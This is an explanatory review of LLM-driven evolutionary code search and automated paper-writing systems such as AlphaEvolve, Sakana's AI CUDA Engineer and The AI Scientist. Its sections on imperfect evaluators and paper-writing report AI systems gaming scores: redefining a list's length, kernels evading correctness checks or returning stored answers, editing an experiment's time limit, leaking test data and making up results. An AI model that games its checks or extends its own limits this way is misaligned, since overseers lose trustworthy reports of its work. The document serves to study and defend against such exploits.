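The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, which is lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. On 26 and 32 circles, which are common benchmarks for this kind of search, Sander's system matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but didn't beat them.

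### What a checked result is worth

Readers can accept the mathematical results without trusting Google, the language model or the search. The FunSearch code repository includes the cap sets as lists of numbers, so anyone can write a short program to check them. The 11-by-21 grid has 219,450 ways to choose three rows and three columns, and a computer can check them all in moments.

This check confirms the object's validity and size, but not that the result is new, which depends on what other people have published. Novikov and colleagues qualify their comparisons with the best known solutions with "to the best of our knowledge", and the Zarankiewicz paper includes a similar qualification.

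A result can be valid and new but still unimportant. FunSearch found a set of 754 points for a problem about sending messages over a noisy channel, where the previous best was 748. But information theorists are interested in the channel's error-free capacity, and the new set apparently didn't improve the best estimate of it.

A discovery can also be unexplained. Two of the seven Zarankiewicz programs that reached the exact maximum do little more than print out a finished grid, which proves that such a grid exists but doesn't show how to build one of another size. The 512-point cap set is better understood, because people simplified FunSearch's program by hand until they had an explicit description of the set.

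### Davis's critique of FunSearch

FunSearch attracted a lot of excited press coverage, most of which Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, considers unjustified. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, he calls FunSearch moderately interesting but sees no clear case that it contributed more to mathematics than earlier AI systems had. He says he isn't an expert on the mathematics and can't judge how much the new bounds matter.

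Davis gives several reasons for his scepticism:

- **Range.** FunSearch's creators say it "works best" under certain conditions, such as a fast evaluator and detailed scores. Davis suspects that this should read "works at all".
- **Understanding.** FunSearch only shows the language model earlier functions and never tells it what problem it is solving. Even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it.
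- **Human credit.** Davis considers the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project. He attributes it to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and a leading expert on cap sets, and gives him "99.99% of the credit".
- **Selection.** The paper reports four problems without saying whether the team tried others and failed.

Davis also asked whether the team had tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its own successes and failures. Alhussein Fawzi, one of FunSearch's creators, replied that they had first tried it directly on constructions, where it didn't scale to large problems, and that they hadn't tried it on functions.

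Some of these criticisms apply less to AlphaEvolve. Its prompts can describe the problem, so a better model can make use of that description. The worry about selection doesn't apply to the results of the 67-problem study. Davis also saw "essentially zero reason" to expect FunSearch or any related technique to help with society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which saves 0.7% of Google's computing, is a useful engineering result, though most people wouldn't call the problem it solves a pressing challenge for society.

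His point about range has held up better. Every success since then has needed an evaluator, and usually one with a detailed score.

FunSearch's own experiments show that the language model contributed a great deal, however much it understood. The team replaced the model with random code changes, which they tuned by hand with knowledge of FunSearch's best programs. This version performed better than they expected, but after more than 50 million programs, none of its runs came within 240 points of the complete admissible set, which has 3,003 points. The full system needed about two million programs when it succeeded.

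### Does evolution beat plain sampling?

Researchers can trust a result because the evaluator has checked it, and the evolutionary loop is supposed to help find that result. To test whether the loop helps, researchers remove it, ask the language model for many independent programs, and keep the one the evaluator scores highest.

The FunSearch team tested their system without evolution on the admissible set problem. None of five runs found the complete set, even with as many programs as the full system. This is decent evidence that the evolutionary loop mattered on that problem with a weak 2023 model.

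Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One is independent sampling. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. It never favours the programs with the best scores. Each method had $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. These are six of the nine results, with AlphaEvolve's published values for reference:

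| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
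| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, which may explain its large lead on the kissing number.

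The comparison has two weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. Sequential sampling also keeps an element of evolutionary search, because the model still builds on earlier programs. Its success is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate selection methods than against revising earlier work.

Relying on a single run can be misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (September 2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. On a task about sending data between clouds cheaply, the system EvoX ranked last by the expected score of a single run but first by the best score from 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied with the task, the system and the size of the budget.

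In October the same team compared these runs with independent sampling at equal cost, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They point out that most earlier comparisons let both methods generate the same number of programs. This favours evolution, whose prompts are longer because they contain earlier programs. An evolved program took about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one 4,000 to 6,000, so sampling gets roughly six times as many attempts for the same money.

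When both methods used the same number of tokens, and after the researchers removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. One of the 12 was a statistical tie. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution won those by 23% to 28%. Independent sampling also did worst on this problem in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well on Heilbronn because further changes to a good program keep raising its score for a long time.

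The October paper says that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the search budget is counted, but its results only partly support this. Once the faulty programs were removed, evolution led sampling by an average of only 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Removing the faulty programs made a much bigger difference than counting tokens, since one of them had scored five times as high as sampling's best. The comparison also stopped when sampling had nearly levelled off and evolution was still improving, so the researchers treat their margins as lower bounds.

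A margin of 5% isn't necessarily small. FunSearch's 512 points are only 3.2% more than the previous best of 496, and the latest improvement in packing 26 circles was 0.005%. In engineering, a method that gets within 4% of the best score with less effort may be the sensible choice, but for someone trying to break a mathematical record, falling 4% short can mean discovering nothing new.

The loop probably helps a lot on problems like Heilbronn and the admissible sets, but on many others plain sampling gets close. None of this casts doubt on results that passed a sound evaluator.

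### Where the gains come from

Even when evolution wins, a higher score doesn't show whether the search found a new idea or just adjusted some numbers. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems and used a language model to classify every change to the code. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200 changes.

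The most common kind of change was tuning constants, but the changes most likely to raise a score were others, such as bringing in an outside software library, making the code faster or restructuring the algorithm. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the typical winning program was only six steps away from the seed, although each run had 100 steps. Most of the budget went on branches that led nowhere. These figures suggest that simpler methods have plenty of room to catch up, although a search can waste a lot of effort and still succeed.

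People can sometimes achieve more by changing the problem than by improving the search. One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns an uncertainty inequality, which limits how concentrated a function and its frequency spectrum can both be. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method that Gideoni and colleagues compared found the same value. They then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and the optimisation was easier. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the original search had achieved.

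Results also depend on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. The system reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If one system gets such hints and another doesn't, comparing them partly measures the expertise of the people who wrote the prompts.

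The 67-problem study needed only a few hours of preparation per problem, but its questions already had precise mathematical statements. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. That work is easy to miss in a list of records because it becomes part of the evaluator before the successful search starts.

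## What goes wrong when the evaluator is imperfect?

An evaluator can be faulty in three ways. It can pass invalid candidates, its scores can include random noise, or it can correctly measure something other than what people want. Any of these faults might do little harm in a single test. But a search scores thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, so it is likely to select candidates that scored well because of a fault and then build on them.

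### Invalid candidates that pass

Even mathematical evaluators have loopholes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators checked only a limited number of points when a condition, such as a function never being negative, had to hold everywhere. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

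Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function (*x* − 0.005)<sup>2</sup> − 0.00002 passes, because the squared part is at least 0.000025 at every tested point, but at *x* = 0.005 the function equals −0.00002. Testing more points makes the gaps smaller, but a search can still find a function that dips below zero inside one.

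*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploits were common when 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. One mathematician said that AlphaEvolve had made its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define a list type and set what the standard length function returns for it. If the evaluator uses that function to count the points in a solution, the candidate program can make the count any number. Another mathematician often found that AlphaEvolve was cheating in experiments that seemed to be going well.

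The resulting scores can be mathematically impossible. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, ran searches on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the best known sum of the radii is about 2.636. Some searches with a strong model reported scores above 10 billion. The sum cannot exceed √(26/π) ≈ 2.88, because the circles' areas add up to at most 1 and, for a fixed total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal.

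### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known engineering case comes from Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 20 February 2025) described a system that wrote GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming these processors.) The system translated code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel, then ran an evolutionary search for faster versions. Its evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, within a tolerance, and timed the kernel.

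The team used KernelBench, a set of 250 such operations. They reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186 and more than 50 times on a few operations. They also released over 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

Anyone could now run the kernels, and within about two days users of the social network X had found that the claims didn't hold up. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's press report *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the evaluation code. He also pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

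Sakana then published a correction thanking the user @main_horse for testing the kernels, according to Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The company admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, likened this to marking one's own homework.

A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-examined Sakana's kernels for 59 of the KernelBench problems. A language model reviewed the kernels for each problem from fastest to slowest, rejecting any it found to be cheating or only calling PyTorch's own functions, until it accepted one or ran out. It accepted a kernel for 52 of the problems. On average these were 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch, a much smaller speedup than Sakana had announced. The review used Sakana's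 published timings, so it couldn't correct any measurement errors.

### Scores with random noise

A program's running time varies from run to run, and a model's accuracy varies each time it is trained. Each score is therefore the candidate's true value plus some luck, and choosing the highest score favours lucky candidates.

Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution. The table gives the average amount by which the best score exceeds the true value, in standard deviations of a single run:

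| Number of candidates | One run each | Average of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 2,500 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

For example, if 2,500 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and their measured accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest measured accuracy will be about 83.5%. Averaging five runs per model divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the overestimate from about 3.5 points to 1.6, but it takes 12,500 runs instead of 2,500.

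Researchers can use less compute by rerunning only the winner and discarding the score that made it win. The average of five new runs is then an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score. If they instead average the winning score with four new ones, they keep a fifth of the original luck, or 0.7 standard deviations. Rerunning only the winner doesn't recover a better candidate that lost through bad luck, so some averaging during the search may still be worth the extra runs.

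Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the problem less severe. If their true values vary as much as the noise does, and both follow normal distributions, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. Averaging five runs per candidate cuts this share to a sixth.

In the study with the mathematicians, scores in some experiments kept rising by chance, without real progress. The participants learned to check whether each gain was larger than chance and rounding error could explain. Noise affects any search that has to train a model to score a candidate, including Google's use of AlphaEvolve to design safety classifiers for its Gemini models. It also affects paper-writing systems that try many variants and report the best test result.

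Averaging repeated timings reduces only random errors. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* notes that dozens of KernelBench problems finished within microseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor. In such short tasks, most of the measured time can come from the main processor preparing to launch the kernel. That overhead is present in every run, so averaging a thousand runs would not remove it.

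### A correct score for the wrong goal

Some of Sakana's largest speed-ups came from comparison with slow code, not from a broken correctness check. The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This operation only rescales each row of the other matrix, but the PyTorch code in KernelBench performs a full matrix multiplication, including all the zeros. A kernel that rescaled the rows was 51 times as fast and its output was correct, but a competent programmer would never have used the slow version it was compared with.

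Another KernelBench task applies softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so for a single number the answer is always 1. The task begins with a slow calculation, which therefore has no effect on the result. A kernel that put in the 1 directly scored a 124-fold speed-up. It gives the right output for every input, but it is useless to anyone who wanted a faster way to do the calculation.

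Sakana's team reviewed 200 KernelBench tasks and excluded more than 80 for flaws like these. The average speed-up of their newer system then fell from 3.13 to 1.49. The team used a language model to flag tasks with an inefficient PyTorch version, so the 1.49 figure depends partly on that model's classifications.

A goal can also be too narrow. The follow-up system optimised each kernel for speed on one input size. For two simple operations, the resulting kernels lost some of their speed advantage on other sizes, while those for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept theirs. The score was accurate for the size tested, but most users need a kernel that works well on many sizes.

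### How one exploit spreads

If one candidate in a thousand happens to exploit the evaluator, a search that tries 2,500 candidates has a 92% chance of producing at least one exploit, which the search then counts as a success.

The circle-packing searches by Ishibashi and colleagues show how quickly this can happen. They had five islands with up to five programs each. For 70% of new candidates, the search chose a parent from the top 20% of an island, which is just the best program when the island is full. A program that exploited the evaluator to score 10 billion would therefore become the parent of about 70% of the new candidates on its island, and no valid program could score high enough to displace it. After every 50 programs, the search also copied the best programs to neighbouring islands, so the exploit could reach all five within a few rounds of copying.

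The prompts make this worse, because the language model learns from the programs it sees. The AI CUDA Engineer's prompts contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that fooled the check and appeared very fast would come last, as the best example to follow. The system could also retrieve kernels from related tasks, so an exploit could spread from one task to another.

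*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* observed this inheritance directly. Once an agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to keep it instead of returning to legitimate methods. In one set-up with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the researchers excluded 306 of up to 2,360 attempts. Counting them would have raised the average speed-up from 2.85 times to 5.34.

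Stronger models may need stricter evaluators, so an evaluator that worked with an older model may not be safe with a newer one. In the circle-packing experiments, a reviewer flagged 7.8% of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. In the kernel study, GPT-5.2 often wrote kernels that ignored their input and returned a fixed or stored answer, which weaker models rarely did. Both studies used only a few OpenAI models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

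### Defences and what they miss

Exact arithmetic closes some loopholes. For the function that dipped below zero between test points, a program could calculate the exact minimum instead of testing points. But many tasks have no exact answer to compare with. Two correct GPU kernels can round numbers differently, so the evaluator has to allow a tolerance. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 would also accept a kernel that returns only zeros.

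Testing more kinds of input helps an evaluator catch faulty code. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined ten faulty kernels that had passed a tolerance check on inputs of one shape. Its stricter tests caught all ten and raised no false alarms on 16 correct kernels. The faults came from a prepared collection, so the result doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes.

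Independent re-verification means that another person or program checks the finished result without relying on the original evaluator. Outsiders caught the AI CUDA Engineer's errors this way, which was possible only because Sakana had released the kernels. The 67-problem study did something similar with AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the size of each set and a proof, and the study compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

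Repeating an evaluation can't show that it measures the wrong thing. For example, anyone who reruns the diagonal-matrix kernel against the same PyTorch code will also find a huge speed-up.

A held-out measure, one not used in the search, can expose gains that depend on the test conditions, as the new input sizes did for Sakana's kernels. It would not have caught the softmax kernel, which is correct on every input. It also stops being held out if people use it to choose between searches. If 20 results are equally good, the best held-out score among them will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, because of luck.

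Running times can also be checked against the hardware's physical limits. A kernel that has to move 3 GB of data on a processor that can move 3,000 GB per second needs at least a millisecond. The kernel study flagged any result more than 10% faster than such a limit, but results were rarely that fast, because most exploits weren't that extreme. If a kernel that does all the work takes four milliseconds and one that skips a step takes two, both are slower than the limit, so the check flags neither.

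People can also look for loopholes before the search starts. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critic, a language model that reads the set-up and warns of known kinds of exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls it effective at catching common problems early, but new exploits appeared regularly during the searches. The mathematicians often ran a short trial search, checked which loopholes it had exploited, and fixed the evaluator before starting again.

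Another option is to have a second agent read the code of high-scoring candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues did this before allowing any candidate to become a parent. They argue that it improved the search with the stronger model, but their best scores don't support this. The best scores in the two set-ups with the reviewer were 2.63110 and 2.63599. After the researchers removed every score above 3, the best score in both set-ups without it was also 2.63599. The reviewer also used part of the budget, which left room for about a quarter fewer candidates. Two runs per set-up are too few to show whether the reviewer helped.

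A simple cut-off works for circle packing because people know roughly what the best score should be. It would miss an invalid packing with a score of 2.64, which the second agent might catch. But that agent is a learned judge and also makes mistakes. In the follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer, Lange and colleagues tuned three language-model checkers to spot different errors in kernels, and the checkers were 73% to 82% accurate on small test sets. The team used them only to decide which kernels to test on real hardware, so wrongly accepting one did little harm.

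Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent cheating. The kernel study repeated four set-ups with GPT-5-mini after adding such instructions to the prompt. The number of attempts flagged as cheating fell in two set-ups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

Even with added defences, an evaluator guarantees only what it checks. For a cap set, it checks the whole claim. For a GPU kernel, even a sound evaluator establishes only that the output was close enough to the reference on the inputs tested, and that the kernel took a certain time on one kind of processor. Separate evidence is needed to show that the kernel works on other inputs or was worth writing.

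## What happened when AI systems wrote whole research papers?

A paper-writing system has no fixed evaluator, so something else has to decide which experiments to keep and which results to write up. In The AI Scientist, another language model makes most of these decisions. Sakana AI and its university partners released a first version in 2024 and a second in 2025, and described both in *Nature* in March 2026.

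### From an idea to a finished paper

After a person chooses the research area, The AI Scientist comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it.

In the first phase, a language model builds a list of proposals. Each has a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting, and an experiment plan. The system searches Semantic Scholar, an online database of papers, and drops ideas that are too similar to published work. In the 2024 version, the model also rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

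The 2024 version needs a code template for each topic's experiments, such as a short program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A coding assistant changes the template for up to five experiments, one after another. If an experiment crashes, the assistant gets the error message and up to four more tries.

The system takes notes on every experiment. A language model then uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference paper template section by section, and searches for other papers to cite. The Automated Reviewer grades the finished paper.

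Lu and colleagues ran the 2024 version with four language models on three templates, and it turned 616 ideas into 269 finished papers. The Automated Reviewer's average scores for the 12 combinations of model and template ranged from 1.1 to 3.4, on a scale where 5 is a borderline accept. Only one combination produced a paper that scored 5.

They also examined one of the better papers closely. It proposes a change to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in small steps. The main numbers match the experiment logs exactly, and on one dataset the error measure fell by 12.8%. On another dataset it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper describes as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also names the wrong graphics processor, because the system had no information about which one it was running on and guessed.

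### A tree search with a learned judge

The 2025 version doesn't need a template. It writes its own code and explores many variations of an experiment in a tree search. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, code, measurements and plots. The search repeats these steps:

1. A language model, by default Claude Sonnet 4, writes a plan and the code for it. The system runs the code for up to an hour.
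2. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images looks for faults such as missing legends or misleading graphs. Any fault also makes the node buggy.
4. The system picks several nodes and gives each a "child". The child of a buggy node is an attempt to repair it, and the child of a working node is an attempt to improve it.

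GPT-4o chooses which working nodes to improve. It considers the measurements, how the training went and how good the plots are.

The search has four stages. The system builds a working prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes or changes parts of the method to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes and picks one to start the next stage from. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random numbers so the paper can report averages.

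A learned judge therefore selects the winner at every stage. The measurements it uses are also less reliable than the scores from AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluator. In The AI Scientist, a language model chooses the metrics after it has an idea, and the search also rewrites the code that computes them. A node can look better because its method improved or because its measurement went wrong, and the judge has to distinguish the two.

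Lu and colleagues saw this kind of error in their language-modelling experiments. A language model should predict each token from the ones before it, but the system sometimes wrote code that leaked later tokens to the model, which made its predictions look better than they were. In other runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

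### The workshop trial

The team submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out whether they could pass human review. Workshops are smaller meetings with lower standards, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about methods that had not worked as hoped.

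The conference and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the outcome.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short of that threshold. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the successful paper if the team hadn't withdrawn it. But Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers didn't do their usual final review, so they could in theory still have rejected it.

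No person edited the text, code or figures of the three papers. People did choose them, though, from a much larger number that the system had produced:

| Topic of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Manuscripts written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise and calibration | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
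| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

These counts come from Lu and colleagues. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in an earlier preprint on the same trial, reported only about 40 ideas. In both accounts, people first picked three ideas that suited the workshop's theme and later chose one manuscript for each. Lu and colleagues add that the ideas had to seem feasible. They also report that people discarded attempts in which the code had errors or didn't test the idea properly, and manuscripts with broken citations, missing figures or other obvious faults.

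Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would. Lu and colleagues add that the same three papers would have existed without any selection, but at a higher total cost.

That's true, but someone would still have had to find them among the other 34 manuscripts. If the team had submitted all 37, The AI Scientist would have written almost half of the workshop's submissions. The experiment shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but it didn't test whether the system can tell which of its papers are acceptable.

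Other companies have reported acceptances. Intology's system Zochi produced a paper that was accepted to the main track of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, where the bar is higher than at a workshop. People helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Sakana AI did disclose how many papers it had generated and submitted.

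### What the accepted paper claimed

The accepted paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who can work out 3 + 4 and 5 × 2 can usually work out 3 + 5 × 2. Neural networks often do worse on new combinations than their results on familiar examples would suggest.

The AI Scientist's idea was to add a penalty during training. The network in question was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and turns each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training normally minimises the network's prediction error. Here it minimised

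prediction error + λ × (size of the changes between successive embeddings),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope was that smoother embeddings would help the network to learn reusable parts.

The original plan included two standard tests of compositional generalisation, as well as machine translation and questions about geography, but the finished paper used only short, artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty didn't significantly improve accuracy on the test expressions and sometimes made it worse. Accuracy also fell as the expressions became more complex, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty may conflict with the network's main task and recommends trying other methods.

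The workshop's reviewers liked the topic and the clear account of a negative result. One praised the baseline and the follow-up tests, which helped explain why the penalty hadn't worked, and thought the finding about complex expressions was important. The reviewers also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should help, and tests on other kinds of network and on tasks beyond arithmetic.

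### Why the overlap matters

After the paper was finished, the developers inspected its code and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The program had generated both sets by sampling random expressions without checking for duplicates.

This is a serious flaw in a paper about generalisation, because a network can answer a question it saw in training from memory. Let *s* be the network's accuracy on expressions it has seen and *u* its accuracy on new ones. The measured accuracy is then

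0.57*s* + 0.43*u*,

although only *u* says anything about generalisation. If the network has memorised every expression it saw, its measured accuracy is at least 57% even if it gets every new expression wrong.

The overlap can also hide a real improvement. Penalties like this one often make it harder for a network to memorise its training data, which can lower *s* while raising *u*. Here is a hypothetical example:

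| | Accuracy on seen expressions | Accuracy on new expressions | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 100% | 50% | 78.5% |
| With the penalty | 90% | 60% | 77.1% |

The penalty improves generalisation by ten percentage points in this example, but measured accuracy falls slightly. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude, as the accepted paper did, that the penalty had failed.

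The experiment is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the penalty is useless. The conclusion may well be right, and the developers didn't claim otherwise. Even removing the duplicates might not have been enough, because two random samples can contain many of the same combinations in slightly different expressions. A stronger test would deliberately keep certain combinations out of the training data.

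The program calculated the accuracy correctly, but the accuracy did not represent what it was supposed to. A few lines of code could have counted the duplicates, but neither the system nor the people who selected the manuscript required this check before submission. Neither of the two reviews the team was allowed to publish mentions the overlap.

The developers found other errors. The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. One figure caption misinterprets the results. Another figure shows a network with attention (a mechanism for focusing on the relevant parts of a sequence) clearly beating the plain LSTM, which contradicts the text. That network reached 100% accuracy mostly because the task was easy, and its accuracy dropped considerably when the developers made the task harder.

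The description of the penalty was also misleading. The developers worried that readers would think the penalty applied to the LSTM's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence) rather than to the embeddings. At least one reviewer did, and the published review describes a penalty on changes in the hidden state.

The developers judged the paper a borderline accept for the workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They advise against taking the system's scientific claims at face value and suggest treating its papers as hints of ideas that a researcher might follow up.

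### Outside tests of the 2024 version

The developers' account is quite candid, but they chose which papers to examine in depth. In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan describes an evaluation by Beel and colleagues as the first systematic, hands-on study of the system, and repeats it on a smaller scale. Both tests used the 2024 version, so they don't show how well the tree search works.

Beel and colleagues used an AI system to run 12 complete research cycles on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, such as those that suggest films. Five of the 12 failed because of coding errors. The system labelled familiar ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a standard technique in which a model learns from a few examples at a time. The papers had a median of five citations, most of them old, and some contained placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". The system also made up some of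 the numerical results.

In Papoyan's replication, three of eight experiments failed. The system proposed five ideas and labelled four of them as novel, but Papoyan already knew all five. Papoyan relied on general knowledge of the field, not a systematic search, but one of the ideas, a comparison of batch sizes, is clearly old. Papoyan blames the system's literature search, which compares keywords and not the content of papers.

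The replication isn't fully independent, since Beel's research group hosts it. The samples are also small, and the two studies' combined eight failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 65%. Whatever the exact rate, one confident mistake about a textbook technique is enough to show that the novelty check can't be trusted on its own.

The AI Scientist has also produced at least one good idea before people published it. Lu and colleagues mention that a human team later pursued the same idea independently and published it in a physics journal to some acclaim. The human team carried it out better than The AI Scientist had.

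### Do better models write better papers?

The developers expect better models to fix many of these problems. Lu and colleagues generated papers with language models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and found that newer models' papers generally scored higher. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this a "scaling law" and takes it as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable.

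The Automated Reviewer, the developers' own learned judge, supplied those scores. It accepted around half of the papers that a real conference had rejected. Each point on the graph averages only three or six papers. The developers also found that more experiments per paper led to higher scores. The 30 scores for each experiment budget came from only six papers, which the Automated Reviewer graded five times each.

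The bigger problem is that the Automated Reviewer reads only the finished paper, not the code or experiment logs. It would have had no direct way to discover that 57% of a test set was in the training data. If a newer model writes more clearly, cites more papers and draws better graphs, its score can rise even if its experiments are no sounder. Some of the improvement is probably real, since a paper without placeholder text or made-up tables is a better paper, but the scores aren't enough to tell how much of the rise comes from better science.

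Lu and colleagues thought better models could soon overcome many of the coding and debugging problems. They were less confident about what they call taste, such as the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

### A harder test in 2026

Kirgis and colleagues tested much newer models without relying on a learned judge or conference reviewers. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

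One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for spreadsheet-like tables is given data that no longer resembles the data it learned from. Both were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, another leading machine-learning conference.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for calls to the language model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and full access to the web. People extended the deadline from five days to six, fixed a software bug, and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the research.

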